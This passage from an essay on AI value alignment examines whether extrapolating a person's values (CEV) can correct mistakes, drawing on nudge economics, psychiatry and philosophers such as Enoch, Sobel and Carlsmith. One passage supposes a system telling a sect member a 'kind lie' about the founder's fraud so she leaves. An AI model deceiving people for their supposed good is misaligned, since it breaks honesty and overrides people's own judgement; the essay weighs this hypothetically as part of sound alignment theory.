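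- The planner could go by what the person chooses in most situations. But anyone can multiply situations by adding trivial variations, and an unusual setting may be the one in which he thinks best. Designers who weight reflection paths face the same difficulty over counting.
- The planner could keep only groups of choices that fit together. But any single choice is consistent with itself, so the planner has to decide how large a group must be.
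- The planner could keep only simple choices between two options. But these can go round in a circle.

Mara poses a different problem because her choices do not conflict. She obeys the founder at home, at meetings and when alone, so the criterion clearly ranks obedience above independence. A designer would have to delete some of her choices to change that ranking. The deletion rule gives some grounds for doing so, since Mara thinks she is giving her house to a prophet's sect and is wrong about what the gift will achieve. But nearly all her important choices rest on the same belief, so few would remain after the deletion.

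For people with few reliable choices, such as those with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of otherwise similar people whose decisions are not suspect. For Mara, a designer might use the choices of former members of the sect, while her teachers would use those of members who had overcome their doubts. Bernheim and Rangel would also let a planner treat a choice as suspect if a simple test showed that the person had ignored critical information. In Jonas's hospital, the professors would have written that test, and Jonas would have failed it for ignoring what they believed about bad air.

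### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein say that their nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves", a standard meant to keep the planner's own values out of the decision. But the same person may judge differently before a nudge, after it, and with full information and perfect self-control.

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles*, the economist Robert Sugden argued that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard. The first covers a wide range of nudges but no longer amounts to a rejection of paternalism. The second makes the claim that people want to make the choices they are nudged towards meaningful, but applies to far fewer cases. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2*, a 2019 summary of the exchange, identifies these cases as problems of self-control, which Sugden thinks are fairly rare.

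Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, conceded that the standard is somewhat ambiguous and distinguished three kinds of case. Some people already have clear preferences, and a nudge helps them get what they want, as a clear sign helps a traveler. Others have a self-control problem, which a nudge helps them overcome. In the remaining cases, people would be content with the results of different nudges, or the nudge produces the preference they later use to judge it.

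In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins (2018) quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who was automatically enrolled in a cheap but limited health plan and prefers it. Had she started with a different plan, she would have been just as content with that one, so her satisfaction afterwards cannot show which plan she should have had. In such cases, Sunstein suggests investigating welfare directly or finding out what informed people typically select when they choose actively.

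Sugden (2018) stood by his criticism in a reply also called *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), he thinks it matters less whether someone judges before or after the nudge than whether her judgement depends on the context. If it does, a planner cannot use her judgement to decide which context to put her in. He also objects that a planner who pursues welfare by some measure other than the person's own preferences may end up pursuing the planner's own interests.

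I think Sugden has the stronger argument about people like Mary. Sunstein's proposals may well lead to good health plans, but they rely on research or other people, so Mary is no longer the judge.

Mara's case is a more serious version of Mary's, because Mara could end up content whether she went deeper into the sect or left it. Studying what informed, active choosers select might help her if some of them had checked the founder's predictions. The same method would have harmed Jonas, because his well-read colleagues typically chose not to wash their hands.

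### From cafeterias to extrapolated values

Economists' corrections are most convincing when they concern the means to an end and an outside measure shows which means is better. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy energy on a needlessly expensive tariff are making a mistake. The energy is the same, the customers would presumably rather pay less, and anyone can check the bill. The American pedestrian also has an uncontroversial aim. Both cases resemble Fred's choice of box A, and a designer could correct Mara's beliefs about the founder's predictions in much the same way, given an accurate record of those predictions.

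Even in the cafeteria case, Joe has to weigh pleasure against health, and economists and philosophers could not agree on whether he makes a mistake. Value extrapolation has to handle much harder questions, such as whether Mara would still value faithfulness for its own sake. The critique of the inner agent therefore applies to CEV at least as strongly, since more knowledge and faster thought may leave an idealized self undecided, like SuperReasoner. CEV is better suited to this problem than most purification methods, because it can leave a question open where people's wishes do not converge.

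Bernheim and Rangel warn that if a planner admitted every conceivable choice situation, conflicts between choices might make choice almost useless as a guide. An extrapolation that samples many possible lives comes much closer to admitting every situation than any study of shoppers does. Requiring unanimity across all those lives would probably leave few of Mara's values ranked, so a designer would have to accept less than unanimity or exclude some lives.

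The most useful practice to borrow is Bernheim and Rangel's suggestion to mark a disputed situation as provisionally suspect, then check whether including it changes the conclusion. A designer could run Mara's extrapolation with and without each disputed exclusion and publish every result. Her teachers and the sect's critics would still disagree about the exclusions, but both could see which ones affected the outcome.

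Infante and colleagues also offer economists a more modest way to describe their work, which they call regularization. For example, a doctor might have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor may need to adjust the answers to fit a consistent model before using them, but can do so without claiming to have found the patient's true preferences. When a decision cannot wait, a designer could be equally modest, but could not then tell Mara that the result was what she really wanted.

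Economists' way of detecting error applies least well to value extrapolation. They usually suspect a mistake when someone chooses differently after only an irrelevant detail has changed, as with the mugs and the cafeteria. They can also observe these choices and repeat the experiment, whereas nobody can observe an idealized self to check a prediction about it. Mara would pass the economists' test because her error affects all her choices in the same direction. Economists would suspect a mistake much sooner in a mild believer who wavered between home and the meeting hall.

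## Where the standard for delusion comes from

Economists suspect a mistake when someone's choices waver, but psychiatrists also have to assess people who never waver. The psychiatric definition of delusion might therefore give us a standard by which Mara's belief in the founder is a mistake and Jonas's belief in handwashing is sound.

### The psychiatric definition

Since 2013, the main text of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, has described delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. The 1994 edition set more conditions, which the 2013 edition keeps in its glossary. Under these conditions, a delusion is a false belief, based on a wrong inference about the outside world, that someone holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. This excludes beliefs that other members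 of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith.

| Condition | Mara | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| The belief survives conflicting evidence | Yes, because she explains failed prophecies as tests | Only if his colleagues' objections count as evidence |
| The belief is false | Yes | No, but his colleagues think so |
| Almost everyone else disagrees | Yes, outside the sect | Yes |
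| The person's culture or subculture does not share it | No | Yes |

The cultural exemption covers Mara's false belief but not Jonas's true one. Only the requirement that a delusion be false clearly counts in Jonas's favor, and the doctors who would have applied it to him in the 1840s thought his belief was false.

Psychiatrists have good reason for the exemption, since without it they might treat an unfamiliar religion as an illness. They want to know whether someone's mind is working normally, and a child who believes what every adult around her believes is learning normally. But a healthy person can be badly mistaken, and value extrapolation has to deal with the mistake. Oddly, the exemption also means that if the founder sincerely believed in his gift before he had followers, he might have met the definition then and stopped meeting it once enough people joined him, although the evidence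 had not changed.

Without the exemption, the standard depends mostly on the condition about conflicting evidence. A designer could apply it by asking Mara and Jonas in advance what would change their minds. Jonas could say that he would give up handwashing if deaths did not fall on a ward that adopted it. Mara may have no answer, because she can explain any failure as a test. This would let the designer tell them apart without judging the founder or the theory of contagion. But many sound convictions would also fail, since few people could name the evidence that would persuade them that cruelty is good.

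The definition is even less useful for values. The older wording counts a value judgement as a delusion only when it is so extreme that it defies credibility, and that depends on what the psychiatrist finds credible. Mara's love of obedience for its own sake is not extreme in this sense, since monks and nuns have cultivated something similar for centuries.

### Why improve a person's attitudes at all?

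A designer who knows all the facts still needs a reason to think that learning them would improve Mara's values and not just change them. In *Why Idealize?* (*Ethics*, 2005), David Enoch argues that idealizing subjectivists have trouble giving such a reason.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) quotes a passage in which Enoch compares idealization to looking after a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery, because there is a correct time and a charged watch is more likely to show it. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Someone who believes in objective value can likewise say that a calm, informed person sees value more accurately. An idealizing subjectivist can't say this, because on that view the idealized person's attitudes create the value.

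According to Enoch, this leaves subjectivists with a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but people often want things that are plainly bad for them. Idealized desires give more plausible results, but if that is the only reason for using them, subjectivists have picked the procedure to fit answers they already believed. Suppose a designer says that the sect distorted Mara's values. Enoch could ask what her undistorted values are if no fact about value exists until the procedure has run.

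One could reply that people already idealize in daily life, since they find out more about an option when they are unsure whether it is good for them. Enoch answers that they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He concedes that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value is in a better position. Many prominent subjectivists have proposed this, as Sobel points out, so the concession applies to much of what Enoch criticizes.

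Sobel himself replies that idealization does track independent facts, but they are facts about what an option would be like, not about how good it is. He compares it to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can clear her palate between flavors, change the order, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and run the test blind so that nobody steers it towards a favorite. These precautions give her an accurate impression of each flavor without assuming that she ought to prefer a particular one. If she wants something only because she has a false picture of it, in a sense she does not want the thing itself.

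This gives a designer a principled reason to correct some of what Mara believes. She may expect that people who leave the sect end up alone and destitute. If they usually don't, her present wish to stay is based partly on a mistaken expectation. To correct it, the designer has to know what happens to people who leave, but does not have to decide how much Mara should like that life.

The ice cream test also shows the limits of this reason. Sobel mentions that toothpaste can affect the first flavor, and everyone agrees that the testers should wait for the effect to pass. It is much less clear whether Mara's upbringing is like the toothpaste or is part of her palate. Her critics would want to remove its influence before asking what she prefers, while her teachers would say it enabled her to appreciate a faithful life. Making her kinder or less hateful raises the same problem, because it changes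 her instead of telling her more about her options.

It is also unclear whether anyone could sample every option accurately. Sobel argued in earlier work that a person who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Similarly, if Mara had lived outside the sect, she could not then find out what a lifetime of unbroken faith feels like from the inside. If she tried the faithful life first, she would bring its habits to everything that followed.

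### Three sources of authority

Sobel gives a reason for adding information, but a designer also has to settle conflicts between Mara's desires and decide how she should reflect on what she learns. Carlsmith considers three possible sources of authority for those choices.

The standard for delusion could come from a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever they think of it. Full information is the strongest candidate, because a person who has it knows all the facts. But it does not determine how much weight she should give to a simple principle that conflicts with a strong intuition. One suggestion is to borrow the standards that work in physics and mathematics, where people can check their answers. Carlsmith asks why those standards should carry over to a subject where, on the subjectivist view, there is no independent answer to check. Full information also does not determine whether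 people should judge in a calm mood or a passionate one. Anyone who fills in these details relies on their own values.

Even the authority of full information is less obvious than it seems. Carlsmith imagines giving full information to a dog called Fido, who would need a vastly larger mind to hold it. It would be strange to ask the resulting creature whether to euthanize the real Fido. If Fido's idealized self has no authority over Fido, a subjectivist has to explain why a human's idealized self is different.

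A second possibility is to use the person's actual attitudes, including her own view of how she should improve. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, but these attitudes can conflict too. Suppose Mara longs to see her sister, who has left the sect, but wishes she didn't have this longing. CEV's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" appears to favor the wish and weaken the longing. Carlsmith asks why a desire about another desire should win, when both are only desires.

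This approach also makes her current view of improvement impossible to correct. People sometimes reject a method of reflection because of where it leads. If Mara learned that her preferred method would make her stop loving her sister, she might reasonably count that against the method. But she can't do that if her present view of the method is final.

The remaining option is to let the idealized self choose the right idealization. This is circular, like telling a group to choose the best voting system by voting under the best voting system. A designer might try to avoid the circularity by accepting any procedure that the resulting person approves of. Carlsmith objects that this kind of self-ratification is too easy to achieve. Mara would end up grateful for forty years of study with her teachers, but she would also end up grateful for forty years among former members. The test would still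 rule out procedures that the resulting person regrets, but successful indoctrination does not usually produce regret.

Adding more checkers does not help, because if ten copies need the approval of ten more, another group can always be asked to check those. Ordinary checking can stop when another check would rarely find a new error, as when an accountant has added up a column twice. The copies have no separate error rate to show when they have checked enough, because the output of their process defines what is valuable.

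Carlsmith considers two responses to this. Further checking may eventually stop changing the result, or some vagueness may be acceptable, as it is with baldness, where some people are clearly bald although no exact number of hairs marks the boundary. He thinks hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium, so he can rule that out even if they disagree about much else. But Mara's plausible selves disagree about the question the designer wants to settle.

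Carlsmith ultimately prefers to treat idealized selves as advisers. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend would be free to reject it. This advice is appealing for someone reflecting on their own life, but it gives less guidance to a designer who has to tell a machine what to do. If Mara could choose her own advisers, she would choose the founder.

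### Four answers

One answer is to judge only how well people handle evidence, since the same rules can apply to everyone. Suppose the founder makes 20 dated predictions, Mara gives each a 90 per cent chance of coming true, and 11 of them do. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Mara scores (11 × 0.1² + 9 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.37, while someone who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether the founder is a prophet. Jonas and his professors could compete in the same way by forecasting deaths on each ward.

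This is the best available standard for beliefs that lead to clear predictions, provided that both sides agree on who records the outcomes. It doesn't work for prophecies too vague to be proven wrong. It also doesn't apply to Mara's love of faithfulness, which involves no predictions, and she may reply that faith was never about predicting things.

Another answer is that only the person's own standards count. If values depend on a person's attitudes, then correcting Mara by someone else's standards produces that person's values instead of hers. Yudkowsky argues similarly that a system can learn about inalienable rights only by asking the people who believe in them, because nothing else in the world records them. Mara's own standards may also include more than her teachers intended, such as her scorn for a rival sect that excuses its failed prophecies.

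But if she applied her standards consistently and still chose obedience, a defender of this answer would have to accept the result. The defender could acknowledge this drawback and still coherently say that she is wrong about the founder but not about what is valuable for her.

In the workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose that designers openly declare a few fixed standards. They argue that an AI system should aim for competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The system may adapt to local values as long as they don't override these standards. Some majorities would object to the standards. For example, the paper cites a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on the job was never justifiable.

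Kazeev and Phan admit that any defense of the floor belongs to a particular tradition, but reply that each standard can be checked against something other than opinion. Accuracy can be checked against facts, competence against outcomes, and honesty against the system's own probabilities. Lawfulness here means that rules apply predictably to everyone, not that every law is just. Views about gender roles can't be checked this way, so a designer can only count how many people hold them.

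Kazeev and Phan's floor differs most clearly from CEV in the case of a kind lie. A system designed only to produce good results might tell Mara that the founder had confessed to fraud, because she would then leave and be happier. A system that followed CEV could tell such lies if extrapolated humanity approved of them, but the floor would forbid them whatever extrapolated humanity wanted. Kazeev and Phan also want designers to publish each version of the floor with reasons, so that the people it affects can challenge it. Jonas would then at least know which of his beliefs the designers had rejected and could bring them the death rates.

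However, the floor may be too low for the cases that its defenders care about. They do not want an AI to endorse certain popular views, such as the view that children need physical punishment, which remains lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Requiring accuracy would correct a parent who thinks that beatings do no harm, but not one who knows about the harm and values obedience more. Requiring competence doesn't rule out the beating either, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine how to measure competence and treat contested goals as legitimate trade-offs. To rule it out, a designer would have to add that a child's welfare matters more than a parent's wish for obedience. The floor would leave Mara's love of obedience in place for the same reason.

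A floor also has to contain somebody's view of the facts. Jonas's professors could have included accuracy in their floor and then measured it against a textbook on bad air. External tests would have protected Jonas only if their designers had used the ward records instead.

A more radical answer is that the search for a person's true values is a mistake. Leibo and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, start from the fact that people follow different standards with friends, with family and at work. If acting well mostly means meeting the standards of each setting, a system needs to know how to behave in Mara's home, at a school or in a hospital, but it doesn't need to discover what she would value after forty years of thought. People who disagree about the founder could still agree that anyone may walk out of a meeting,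 and they could revise such rules as problems arose.

This avoids asking whether Mara is deluded, and it suits everyday assistants better than a superintelligence whose decisions may be hard to reverse. But a designer still has to judge which communities' customs a system should follow, instead of which beliefs are mistaken. Reporting a doubter may be appropriate in Mara's sect, and telling professors that they were killing their patients was inappropriate in Jonas's hospital.

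### Advice for programmers on the other side

Yudkowsky's test of imagining programmers with abhorrent values lets us choose between such answers without first settling who is right. He begins with a simpler case, a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Anyone may advise the programmers on what to do about people like Dennis, but Yudkowsky deletes the adviser's name from the advice before reading it. "Give the world to me" is then useless advice, so the adviser has to propose a general policy.

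The al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's story do the same exercise from their side, asking what they would tell an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. One suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and put it into practice. Another objects that the American would never follow that advice, and that they are looking for rules strong enough to correct errors they might be making themselves without knowing it. A good rule would come with an argument the American could accept, which is that he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers would end up advising him to extrapolate, and to include the whole world because they could not persuade him to include only Muslims.

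Mara's teachers could not offer "assume that the founder is a prophet" as a general rule, because a rival sect would apply it to its own founder. Jonas's professors would like "start from the accepted science of your day", but they would not have wanted the physicians of 1600 to make their theories permanent. Rules about procedure work better because each side could want the other to publish its exclusions before seeing results, include people from outside its group, and compare predictions with a record that both sides trust.

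One weakness of the test is that vague advice passes most easily. Everyone can agree to "correct false beliefs" because each side expects the other's beliefs to be the false ones, but they would disagree once somebody wrote the code. Opponents can also share a mistake, and then neither would think to warn the other. If Mara's sect and its main rival both considered it natural to beat children, they might agree on a procedure that never asked the children.

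The test also has an entry requirement. Yudkowsky considers only projects whose programmers are cautious enough to fear that they are flawed. Mara's teachers regard doubt about the founder as a failure of faith, so they might refuse to take part. Leaving them out seems reasonable, because people who won't consider that they could be wrong can't usefully look for rules that would correct them. But the test then starts from a value judgement, that powerful people should doubt themselves. The sect rejects this standard, though it is modest and probably the easiest to defend.

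His own essay does not always meet the test. He uses the Steve example to show that a good wish can outlast the false belief that first inspired it, but he assumes that Fred will come to see his people's celestial beings as "a myth". If programmers from Fred's islands had written the essay, they might have described an extrapolated Fred who finally understands the celestial beings.

Yudkowsky means this as an illustration, not as something to program into the system. He intends the system to find out the facts for itself and judge such beliefs on its own evidence. He adds that if some sacred book really were the source of all goodness, extrapolation would allow for that too. But programmers have to build the part of the system that decides what the evidence supports, and they may well test it by checking whether it rejects the beliefs they consider myths.

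He is more open about his own standard for values. He says he would decline to help people get certain things even if they coherently wanted them, and he thinks it proper for a CEV to decline as well. He calls this only one person's opinion and does not write it into the procedure. He therefore has his own minimum standard, but unlike Kazeev and Phan, he trusts extrapolated humanity to arrive at something like it.

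### Comparing the four safeguards

All four safeguards require a designer to make a judgment, but the judgments differ, and opponents would find some easier to accept than others.

| Safeguard | Error it catches | Error it misses | Verdict it requires | Could opponents accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing | Double standards and inconsistent weighing of evidence | Consistent mistakes about whom to trust, and values held for their own sake | How much each piece of evidence should count, and which changes of character are improvements | Yes for arithmetic and for evidence with the names removed, but not for weights that one side has set |
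| Sampling reflection paths | Conclusions that depend on order, mood or company | Errors that every path shares | Which paths to include and how likely to make each one | Perhaps, if the designer publishes the rule before seeing the results |
| Thresholds on convergence and coherence | Confused wishes, and wishes that other people strongly oppose | Mistakes that nearly everyone shares, and harm from leaving things as they are | How much agreement is enough, and whose wishes count | Often, if they agree on the level in advance |
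| Endorsement tests | Outcomes that would horrify almost anyone | Results that suit the person's mistake | Who judges, and how the system explains the result | Usually, since each side keeps a veto, but the veto also protects each side's errors |

Combining the safeguards helps when they miss different things. Suppose each one misses a fifth of all entrenched mistakes. If their misses were independent, all four would miss only 0.2⁴ = 0.16 per cent of mistakes, or one in 625. But suppose none of the safeguards can detect a certain kind of mistake, which makes up one in ten of the total. Each safeguard could still miss a fifth of mistakes overall, by missing about 11 per cent of the others, but all four together would miss about 10 per cent. Adding a fifth safeguard that also couldn't detect that kind of mistake would hardly change this.

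Mara's misplaced trust is likely to be such a mistake. If she has consistently learned that outsiders lie, there may be no double standard for debiasing to correct. Her trust in her teachers then shapes every path the designer samples, so the paths agree and she passes the threshold for convergence. When she inspects the result, she approves it for the same reason. The designer has four favorable results, but they all come from what her teachers taught her about outsiders, so together they are not much better evidence than one. Information about the critics' record on other subjects could change these results, if the designer included it and Mara accepted it.

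The safeguards also all depend on the system's picture of the world. If a system built in the 1840s took it as established fact that bad air causes disease, it would give Jonas's evidence too little weight, and every simulated Jonas would encounter that false theory. His colleagues' extrapolated selves would agree on it. Jonas himself might object at the end, but the system would rely on the same theory to answer him.

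All four safeguards are weakest on values that do not depend on factual beliefs. A designer can show Mara that the founder's predictions fail, and may find that she still loves obedience on every path, that no one outside the sect objects strongly enough to matter, and that she is content with the result. On the subjectivist view, she may then be making no mistake. Anyone who thinks she is still mistaken has to explain why, and the safeguards do not provide that explanation.
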